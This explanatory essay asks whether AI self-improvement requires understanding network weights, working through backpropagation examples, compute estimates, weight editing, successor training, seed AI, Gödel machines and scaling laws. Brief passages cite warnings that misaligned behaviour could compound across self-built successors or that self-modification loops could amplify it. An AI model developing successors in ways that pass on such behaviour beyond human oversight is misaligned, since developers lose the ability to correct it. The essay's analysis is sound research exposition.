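# Whether AI self-improvement requires an AI to understand its own weights

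## What network weights are and the two ways an AI could improve itself

In AI research, self-improvement means that an AI system produces a better AI system. It is recursive when the better system is also better at making further improvements. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a gain as recursive only if it strengthens the capacity to produce further gains, so running an optimiser repeatedly does not by itself qualify. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also popularised the term "seed AI" for a program that starts small and rewrites itself. The idea became a practical subject once language models could write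 software. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's language model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase.

Whether a self-improving AI would have to understand itself depends on what it changes. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. An AI could change these numbers directly, or it could improve the procedure that produces them and run it again. Only the first seems to require knowing what the numbers do, which people understand only in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

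### A network with six weights

Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight and adds up the results. With the inputs 1 and 2, and six weights picked arbitrarily, the sums are:

- first middle unit: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1
- second middle unit: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1.5
- output: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1.5 = 0.5

The middle units also turn any negative sum into zero, though neither sum is negative here. Without a nonlinear step like this, two layers could do no more than one. A single run from input to output, with no change to the weights, is called a forward pass.

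A language model does the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. Software first cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. The network then outputs a score for every token that might come next. The numbers it computes for a token at a given layer are the token's hidden state at that layer. In the example, the hidden state is the pair 1 and 1.5.

Suppose the right output was 1. The network missed by 0.5, and the usual measure of error, the square of the miss, is 0.25. To train the network, a program computes the gradient, a list that gives for every weight how a small change in it would change the error. The program starts at the output and works backwards. Calculus gives the slope of the error at the output as 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so a slightly higher output would reduce the error. The last weight multiplies 1.5, so its entry in the gradient is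 −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. For weights further back, the program first multiplies the −1 by the output weights. For the first middle unit, this gives −1 × 2 = −2. The second input was 2, so the entry for that unit's weight on it is −2 × 2 = −4. Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of its entry, here 0.01 times the entry, from each weight.

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
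| input 1 to middle unit 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.52 |
| input 2 to middle unit 1 | 0.25 | −4 | 0.29 |
| input 1 to middle unit 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.51 |
| input 2 to middle unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| middle unit 1 to output | 2 | −1 | 2.01 |
| middle unit 2 to output | −1 | −1.5 | −0.985 |

A second forward pass gives 0.78 instead of 0.5, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. All six weights changed without anyone having to know what they were for, and at this point none of them really has a purpose. After many steps on many examples, units do come to respond to recognisable things, though no programmer wrote them to do so. The Safety Report gives the example of image networks, whose first layers may pick out edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces.

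The gradient describes only how small changes to the weights affect one error on the examples at hand. If the step in the little network is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the output jumps to 3.35 and the error rises to about 5.5, some 22 times its starting value. The gradient also doesn't show what else would happen if somebody set a weight to zero. Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts of a network compute what, well enough to predict the effect of changing them, and interpretability is the research that aims to provide it.

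### Weights and the recipe behind them

Real models have the same kind of numbers, but far more of them. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, and its file takes up 51.8 gibibytes, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Reading the weights aloud at one per second would take about 850 years. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented on the Kimi site in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, usually called parameters in technical writing.

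People write the training recipe, but no person chose those values. The recipe consists of the architecture (how many units, in what layers, with what connections), the data, the objective that defines the error, the optimiser that turns gradients into changes, the settings and the code that runs it all. For the six-weight network, the recipe is two inputs, two middle units, one output, a single example, squared error and a step size of 0.01. Anyone can find by experiment that a step size of 0.01 works there and 0.1 doesn't. This is recipe knowledge, which means knowing how a change to the recipe changes the result without knowing how the resulting weights work.

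Developers of language models run training in stages, and each stage starts from the weights that the one before it left.

**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the data. The network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and gradient steps reduce its prediction error. According to the Safety Report, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But Mistral, a French company, trained a one-trillion-parameter model in about two months on only 4,000 chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

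**Fine-tuning** continues on a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen, such as questions with good answers.

In **reinforcement learning**, the network writes its own answers instead of learning from model answers. A person or an automatic check scores the network's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a computer can check the answers.

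The stages differ in where the error signal comes from, but in each one a program slightly adjusts all the weights being trained, as in the table above.

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) is an unusually candid account of a whole recipe. Working alone, Vollmer built two language models on about a trillion tokens each: 805 billion for pretraining, 18 billion to make the network handle longer texts, and 200 billion for fine-tuning. By mistake, the optimiser Vollmer had configured never ran, and a standard one trained the attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to each other) throughout pretraining. The result still came second in mathematics among the 30 models in Vollmer's comparison. This matters for self-improvement because gradient descent produced a capable network from a recipe that its designer had partly got wrong, and because a person can state a fault in a recipe in one sentence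 and correct it in the next version, which is hardly ever true of a fault in the weights.

Someone can also have a model's weights without the recipe used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Anyone who downloads such a model has all its weights but can't repeat the training. The developer can repeat it but may be no better at explaining the weights.

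### What a training run costs

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. Two of the six belong to the forward pass, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The other four belong to the backward calculation that yields the gradient. For the weight of −1 between the second middle unit and the output, one multiplication combines the slope at the output with the 1.5 that came in, which gives the weight's entry in the gradient. Another combines the slope with the weight itself and passes the product back to the middle unit, for use in the layer below. Each product then goes into a running sum, which makes two multiplications and two additions. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same ratio for entire layers, where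 the forward pass is one matrix product and the backward pass is two more of equal size. (The first layer is an exception, as Epoch AI notes in a study of the ratio, because it has no layer below it to pass anything to.) OpenAI used this way of counting for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token goes through only a fraction of the network. When applying the rule to these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only that fraction. The rule also leaves out the computation needed to compare every token with every other, which grows with the square of the text's length. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that this computation exceeds the rest only when the text has more tokens than eight times the width of the hidden state, or about 64,000 tokens when the hidden state is 8,000 numbers wide.

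DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and the company pretrained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the compute 33-fold. The same calculation for *Kimi K2* (2025), with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, gives 3.0 × 10²⁴. Neither figure includes the later stages of training.

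Both quantities in the rule are choices in the recipe. How well anybody understands the resulting weights has no effect on the bill.

### Editing the weights or training a successor

Direct editing means changing the weights of an existing network without a training run. The editor uses some or all of the weights, along with evidence of how the network behaves, to choose new values. In the six-weight example, an editor who sees that the second middle unit lowers the output by 1.5 need only change the last weight from −1 to −2/3 to make the output exactly 1. For the inputs 1 and 2, this edit does better than the gradient step that changed all six weights. Whether it helps or hurts on other inputs depends on what that unit does in general.

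Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, defined the task for a language model that edits itself. The model receives its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it can read and replace the numbers. It also has a budget of 20 runs on problems or texts of its choice, to test an edit or to look at its own hidden states. The session refuses any code that computes gradients or starts an optimiser. If θ stands for the weights and Δ for the edit, the model has to find a Δ for which

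accuracy(θ with Δ) > accuracy(θ)

on problems that it didn't see while making the edit. Δ replaces blocks of weights with blocks of the same shape, so an edit of this kind can't add a layer or make the network wider.

This definition does not specify how much the editor understands. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model works from a catalogue with the names and shapes of the 318 blocks it may edit. It proposes one or two edits at a time, and an edit is kept only if the edited model then solves enough additional questions. Such a procedure could make some progress by guessing and checking. At the other extreme, the AI writes an entire network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. Experiments are therefore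 needed to determine how much understanding direct editing takes, and the answer may well change with the size of the network.

Successor training means producing a better network by training it with an improved recipe. The AI uses code, data, the results of earlier experiments and computing power to revise the recipe, and gradient descent turns the recipe into weights. The AI never needs to open a weight file. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe this route in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that no system could do this yet, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

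An AI that fine-tunes a copy of itself is training a successor, even though it changes existing weights, because gradient descent computes the new values while the AI supplies data and settings.

The word "self" fits a successor only loosely. If training starts afresh from random numbers, the new network inherits none of the old one's weights, and the old one remains unchanged. The two belong to a line of systems in which each designs the next. Direct editing is closer to this than it sounds. In the sessions that Fan and colleagues ran, the model doing the editing also stayed fixed throughout. Its edits acted on the runs it requested, and an edited version replaced it only afterwards. The speed of progress depends on whether the new system is better at producing the next one, and hardly at all on whether it counts as the same AI as the old one. Whether they count as the same AI matters more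 for what gets handed down. Favaro and Clark warn that today's models' rare misaligned behaviour, which goes against what their developers intended, could compound as models build their successors.

It is easy to find a better value by eye when a network has six weights. With 27 billion, an editor needs either a good idea of where to look or a great many guesses, while gradient descent works much as it does with six. This suggests that slow progress in interpretability holds back only direct editing, and that an AI can train a successor as fast as computing power and training time permit. But the improvements to training recipes that can be found without looking inside a network may run out, and a lack of understanding would then limit how fast an AI could improve itself by either route.

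## The argument that an AI must understand itself to improve itself

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested having a good enough machine design a better one, and predicted an "explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that made the idea famous, turned it into a short argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines even better than itself.

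Nothing in this argument requires the machine to understand itself. Good did write that people would have to learn more about the human brain or human thought before they could design the first such machine. But he expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that learns from reinforcement, much as a child does, and thought its builders could probably manage without a detailed theory of meaning. The network would largely handle meaning itself if they chose its parameters well (apparently design settings, not individual weights), which they would do by theory, experiment and successive approximation. In today's terms, the builders would have recipe knowledge, and training would set the weights.

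### Seed AI

Self-understanding entered the argument with Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as "an AI that understands its own source code" and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build better hardware. Within two days, another member of the list asked what "understand" meant, and Yudkowsky replied with a link to a design document.

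Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which described four stages. At the lowest, the AI can change code only as an optimizing compiler does, making it faster without changing the algorithm, which Yudkowsky did not count as real understanding. At the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can see what two implementations of the same data structure have in common. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with the algorithm responsible, so it can invent and test new algorithms. At the highest, it can trace the general idea of intelligence through its own thinking down to its code and stored data. A weak AI would start with small parts of itself for which its programmers had supplied clear measures of performance. Later accounts of seed AI added that the AI's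 goals must survive every rewrite, which gives it another reason to know what each part of its code is for.

Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI to understand itself because evolution, which he saw as design-and-test with zero intelligence, rarely finds two changes that are harmful separately but useful together. For example, the genetic code uses 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would wreck almost everything in a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Human engineers routinely plan coordinated changes like this. But evolution did produce human intelligence, so the comparison supports the claim that understanding speeds up improvement and widens its reach, but doesn't show that improvement requires it.

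### Readable code and unreadable weights

Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's competence would be in its source code. In deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, it is in the weights instead. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small language model, and a competent programmer can read them in an afternoon. The same code produces gibberish when it runs a network with random weights and sentences when it runs a trained one. Only the weights differ, and they have no names, comments or division into functions. A programmer can replace a search routine in ordinary software without touching the database it searches, but a neural network stores skills and facts in the same weights.

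A 2021 forum post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, concludes that the network has taken the place of the source code. It notes that in computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed feature detectors in the 2010s. It predicts that architectures and learning algorithms will also be learned instead of designed by hand, and that systems will eventually change faster than people can study them. A commenter objected that the parts of a network have to exchange results in a form other parts can use, and that this should push the network towards consistent internal representations, which researchers may also be able to read.

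Some people who worry about self-improvement don't think deep learning changed much. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* concedes that people may stumble on very powerful AI before it does much work on itself, and that such an AI may solve other hard problems before it solves itself. It still considers a big boost plausible if people set the first general reasoners to work on their own architecture. But architecture is part of the recipe, so that boost wouldn't require anyone to read the weights.

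### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Sceptics can turn the unreadability of weights into an argument against self-improvement:

1. Improving a system requires understanding it.
2. A trained network's competence lies in its weights.
3. Understanding of weights lags behind the networks, and it gets harder as they grow.
4. Therefore an AI's attempts to improve itself will stall.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described the general form of this worry in 2011. He argued that each advance in understanding a complex system makes the next one harder, an effect he called the "complexity brake".

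Whether improvement requires understanding depends on what counts as understanding. The word can cover at least three kinds of knowledge, and the six-weight network has an example of each:

| Kind of knowledge | In the six-weight network | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding | The second middle unit lowers the output by 1.5, so an output weight of −2/3 would give the right answer | Predicting what an edit will do |
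| Recipe knowledge | A step size of 0.01 works and 0.1 doesn't | Choosing better settings for the next run |
| Knowing from tests that a change helped | After the training step, the error is about 0.05 instead of 0.25 | Keeping or rejecting that change |

People often develop techniques that work without fully understanding why. Another commenter on the 2021 post reported improving on three conference papers whose authors had this problem, although their published results were real. One paper's optimiser calculated two gradients for every step and ignored the first when it updated the weights. Using a mixture of both worked better and took almost no extra computation. The original authors had made progress with tests and an incomplete explanation. The commenter made more by thinking harder about the optimiser, which required understanding how it worked but not understanding the weights it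 produced.

If "understanding" means mechanistic understanding, the premise that improvement requires it is false as a general rule. Evolution is one counterexample, and AI research has many more. If "understanding" means knowing from tests that a change helped, the premise is nearly a truism, because nobody could tell an improvement from a failure without some test. But in that sense the lag in understanding weights is irrelevant, because a tester can give a network with 2.8 trillion weights the same questions as one with 27 billion and mark the answers the same way. The argument works only if "understanding" changes its meaning between the first premise and the third.

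A network's competence lies mostly in its weights, so a more competent network needs better weights. The improver does not have to write them, since gradient descent can do that. Some of the competence of a working AI system also lies outside the network. Developers usually build a language model into an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a file editor, and selects its input at each step. Improving this program does not require changing the weights.

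Interpretability lags behind the largest models, but it is less clear that the gap must widen as models grow. A larger network has more parts to explain, but it may also be better at interpretability research. The sceptical argument rests on the unstated assumption that people will keep doing this research. If AI systems do it instead, both the difficulty of the task and the skill of the researcher will increase with model size, and either could increase faster.

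The argument holds when an AI edits its own weights directly and relies on knowing what they do. It applies to training a successor only if knowing how to train models is no longer enough to produce a better one.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a different sceptical argument, that a self-improvement loop is only as good as the automatic signal that replaces human judgment. Code and mathematics have such signals, and training against them has made models much better at both. Salvaggio doubts that this will carry over to the rest of the work of designing a better AI. The evidence is a study in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading conference, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but didn't recognise when an approach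 had failed and they needed to start over. This weakness in acquiring recipe knowledge would slow successor training even if interpretability were complete.

### Changing on proof and changing on trial

Two designs for self-improving programs show how far apart the standards of knowledge can be. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about the environment, the goal (as a utility function u, such as expected future reward) and the program's own initial code. The searcher works through pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof of

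u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(carry on as before)

Carrying on as before includes continuing to search, and so includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite proved to be worth more than carrying on is therefore the best choice available, given the axioms and the time left, rather than just a local improvement. The proof doesn't have to establish the exact value of either option. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

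This is a stricter requirement than mechanistic understanding usually imposes. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must ignore some good changes. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore every change whose proof is too long to find. Proving that new weights would make a language model more useful would require axioms, which nobody has, about the people and software the model will deal with.

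Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the proof and kept the self-modification. Even a change that looks obviously good can fail, they point out, as when a testing tool built for one setup confuses an agent in another. Their system begins with one coding agent, a Python program around a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration goes as follows:

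- The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of its working offspring.
- The parent goes through the logs of its own test, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
- The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (These are the numbers for one of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified.)
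- Every agent that still runs and can edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace single passages, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that makes the changes fixed, progress soon tapered off. The system also made less progress when they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them.

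All of this happened in the agent's code. The SWE-bench run used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, with its weights unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work. The better code didn't depend on that one set of weights. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original agent.

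This comes close to Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI, but only for the readable part of the system. The agent reads its own source code, forms an idea of what is wrong with it and rewrites it. But the model that does the reading and rewriting remains opaque, and the system relies on tests to judge whether a rewrite was good.

Those tests were slow and noisy. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If an agent can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on 60 of them will be off by more than 6 percentage points about one time in three. An error of that size matters little for a gain of 30 points, but it makes the small gains that add up to it hard to measure. Choosing the highest of many scores on a small sample also means choosing partly for luck, as the Polyglot results show. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full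 benchmark.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents. Later systems have loosened these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

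Tests are a poorer substitute for understanding when the aim is to preserve an AI's goals than when it is to improve its performance. A Gödel machine's goal is written into its axioms, and every rewrite must serve its current goal. A language model has no such explicit statement of its goal in its code or weights. A benchmark can miss changes in behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop of self-modification could amplify such changes over the generations. Mechanistic understanding would be more useful to an AI trying to pass on its goals to its successor than to one trying only to raise its successor's score.

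### Can a network contain a model of itself?

One objection is that complete self-understanding is impossible because a network can't hold a model of all its own weights and still have room for anything else. Modeling it would take a larger network, which only a still larger network could model, and so on.

For programs in general, this is wrong. Here is a complete Python program whose output is its own text:

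```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program with a gap in it, and the second fills the gap with the template itself. Programmers call such a program a quine. It isn't bigger than itself, because it constructs its description instead of storing a finished copy. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. For every computable procedure f that takes a program and an input, there is a program p with

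p(y) = f(p, y) for every input y

If a program can do something with another program's text, then some program can do the same thing with its own text. Schmidhuber relies on this in his Gödel machine, whose axioms describe the code that contains them.

An AI doesn't need the trick, because its weights are in a file it can open. It can also run a second copy of the network and watch what the copy does, which doubles the computation but doesn't start a regress. Schmidhuber notes that a program can't reliably read parts of its memory that change while it reads them. This applies to a model's hidden states, which change with every token it takes in, but not to its weights or to a copy's recorded hidden states.

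A model can have access to all its weights without being able to read them all at once. Suppose it can attend to a million tokens and each weight takes up five. It can then read 200,000 weights at a time, so it would need 135,000 readings to cover a network of 27 billion weights. In practice it would write code to search and summarise the file containing them. Either way, it would work part by part, as engineers do with any machine too big to keep in mind.

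This works well if an editor can treat one part separately from the rest, like the last weight of the six-weight network. It works less well if the effect of one change depends on other changes. The 318 editable blocks catalogued in *Self-WSP* form 50,403 pairs, which a patient experimenter could test, but the individual weights of a 27-billion-weight network form about 3.6 × 10²⁰ pairs.

Compression can help, because a useful model of a network may be far smaller than the network. If ten thousand weights only add two numbers, the description "this part adds two numbers" can replace all of them. Such a summary may not exist, though. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short strings to represent the rest. Trained weights are not random and do contain regularities, but if a network stores a million unrelated facts, a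 summary that leaves them out can't predict the answers that depend on them.

There is still a limit on prediction, which Kleene's theorem helps to prove. Suppose a program could always correctly predict whether any given program will answer yes or no. Then one could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it, and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists. Schmidhuber discusses a more general result, Rice's theorem, and replies that it concerns infinite ranges of cases, while only a limited number of events occur in a real machine's lifetime.

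The reply is right about a single forward pass, since the arithmetic always finishes and anyone can find the answer by running it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. An AI that edits its own weights can test the edit on only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, it has to rely on a regularity it has found in the weights or hope that the prompts it tested were typical.

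## Capability gains made without understanding trained weights

Language models improved very quickly over the past decade, even though researchers could explain very little of what the weights computed. This suggests that building better networks does not require mechanistic understanding. The gains came from larger training runs, new architectures and optimisers, better data, learning from stronger models, and reinforcement learning. The inventors of these methods needed many kinds of knowledge, but they hardly ever needed to know what a particular weight did.

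### Choosing a large run from small ones

Much of the improvement came from training bigger networks on more text. A very large run is too expensive to repeat, so its developers have to decide beforehand how to divide the compute between network size and training data. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the network's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on with the same compute.

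Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitting a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures a language model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is how much the network's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is how much limited training data adds. To fit this scaling law, a program searches for the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones.

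The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although two other methods in the same paper pointed to about 20. The fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, and so it stopped too early. The corrected law is

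L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose the budget is 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the amount that went into Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Dividing by six leaves N × D = 9.6 × 10²². Every row of this table uses up that budget:

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.015 |
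| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |

The smallest network is too small to benefit fully from so much text, and the largest is trained on too little. The loss is lowest at about 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. The losses are close, but with the best split between parameters and tokens, a developer could match the loss in the 280-billion row using about 53% of the compute.

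Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model very close to this minimum, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on a large range of tests, and scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. One of their methods used only runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 200 times less than Gopher's budget, and also gave an optimal size much smaller than Gopher's. This is a clear case of recipe knowledge, because the formula depends on the number of weights but not on what any of them does.

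Scaling laws can also mislead. An influential law from 2020 implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data, and for two years they built models that were too big for their training data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible regressions fit the Chinchilla data better than the Chinchilla formula does. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) splits the amount of training data, D, into the number of training steps and the amount of data per step, so that developers can use the law for one more setting, but warns that a fitted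 law may not generalise to large runs.

Even the small runs need care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one chip. They found no visible law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but 256 combinations gave an accurate law that held up to 268 million parameters. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, so the results of a limited search mostly reflect bad settings. Extrapolating further magnified small errors, and independent estimates of E varied wildly.

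### What the other inventions required

Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the tokens of a training text with one another at the same time. Its designers needed to know that reading in sequence leaves parallel chips idle, and that information in an LSTM passes through many steps between distant words. Both facts are clear from the LSTM's design, before any weights are trained.

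Mixtures of experts are a similar case, in which a model has more parameters for the same compute. The designer provides the experts and a component that chooses among them, and training determines what each expert learns.

Optimisers apply the same rule to every weight, whatever its function. Adam, long the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale the step. Its inventors had to think about how gradients vary, but not about what the network would compute. By 2025, a newer optimiser called Muon was starting to displace a variant of Adam, according to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025).

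Choosing training data takes some judgment about which texts are worth learning from, and a lot of testing. Developers train small models on different selections and compare their scores. Some also train a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model.

In distillation, a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. This requires the teacher's outputs but no explanation of how the teacher produces them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

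Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Training compares several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the network learns nothing from the problem. The inventors therefore had to know which answers a program can check and that the network already solved some of the problems, but not how it solved them. The need for some right attempts also suggests why the method works badly on small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this point but stresses that nobody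 has measured the effect of scale cleanly.

Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. People had already found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, and training made this kind of reasoning far more effective. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that early reasoning models improved results on two science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Each answer takes more computation, however, and steady gains in scores tend to require multiplying the number of reasoning tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from the later stages of training alone.

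### How fast recipes have improved

Researchers usually measure progress in training recipes by how much less training compute is needed to reach a given performance. In a 2024 study of hundreds of language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over the decade to 2023.

That study covered only pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure that would also work for newer models, for which the old tests are too easy. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, assuming that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. They then used families of models that share a recipe but differ in compute to estimate how much extra compute alone raises capability. They attributed the remaining improvement to the recipe.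 They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold.

The range is so wide because the method depends on the few model families with enough data, all of them from Meta. Estimating how much compute improves capability from Llama 2 gives a 4-fold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

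Other estimates vary even more. In February 2026, Ho's personal best guess for all stages of training was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and takes its 60× figure from a weighted average. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer and the corrected scaling law, improvements such as new architectures and optimisers have given a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, but in the cost of running models, and distillation probably explains much of it.

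These studies measure different things. Only some include data, and a model distilled from a larger one looks efficient if a study leaves out the larger model's training. Training recipes have probably improved severalfold a year if we count data and the later stages of training, but much more slowly if we count only the learning algorithm.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all of them together gave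 only a 7.9-fold improvement.

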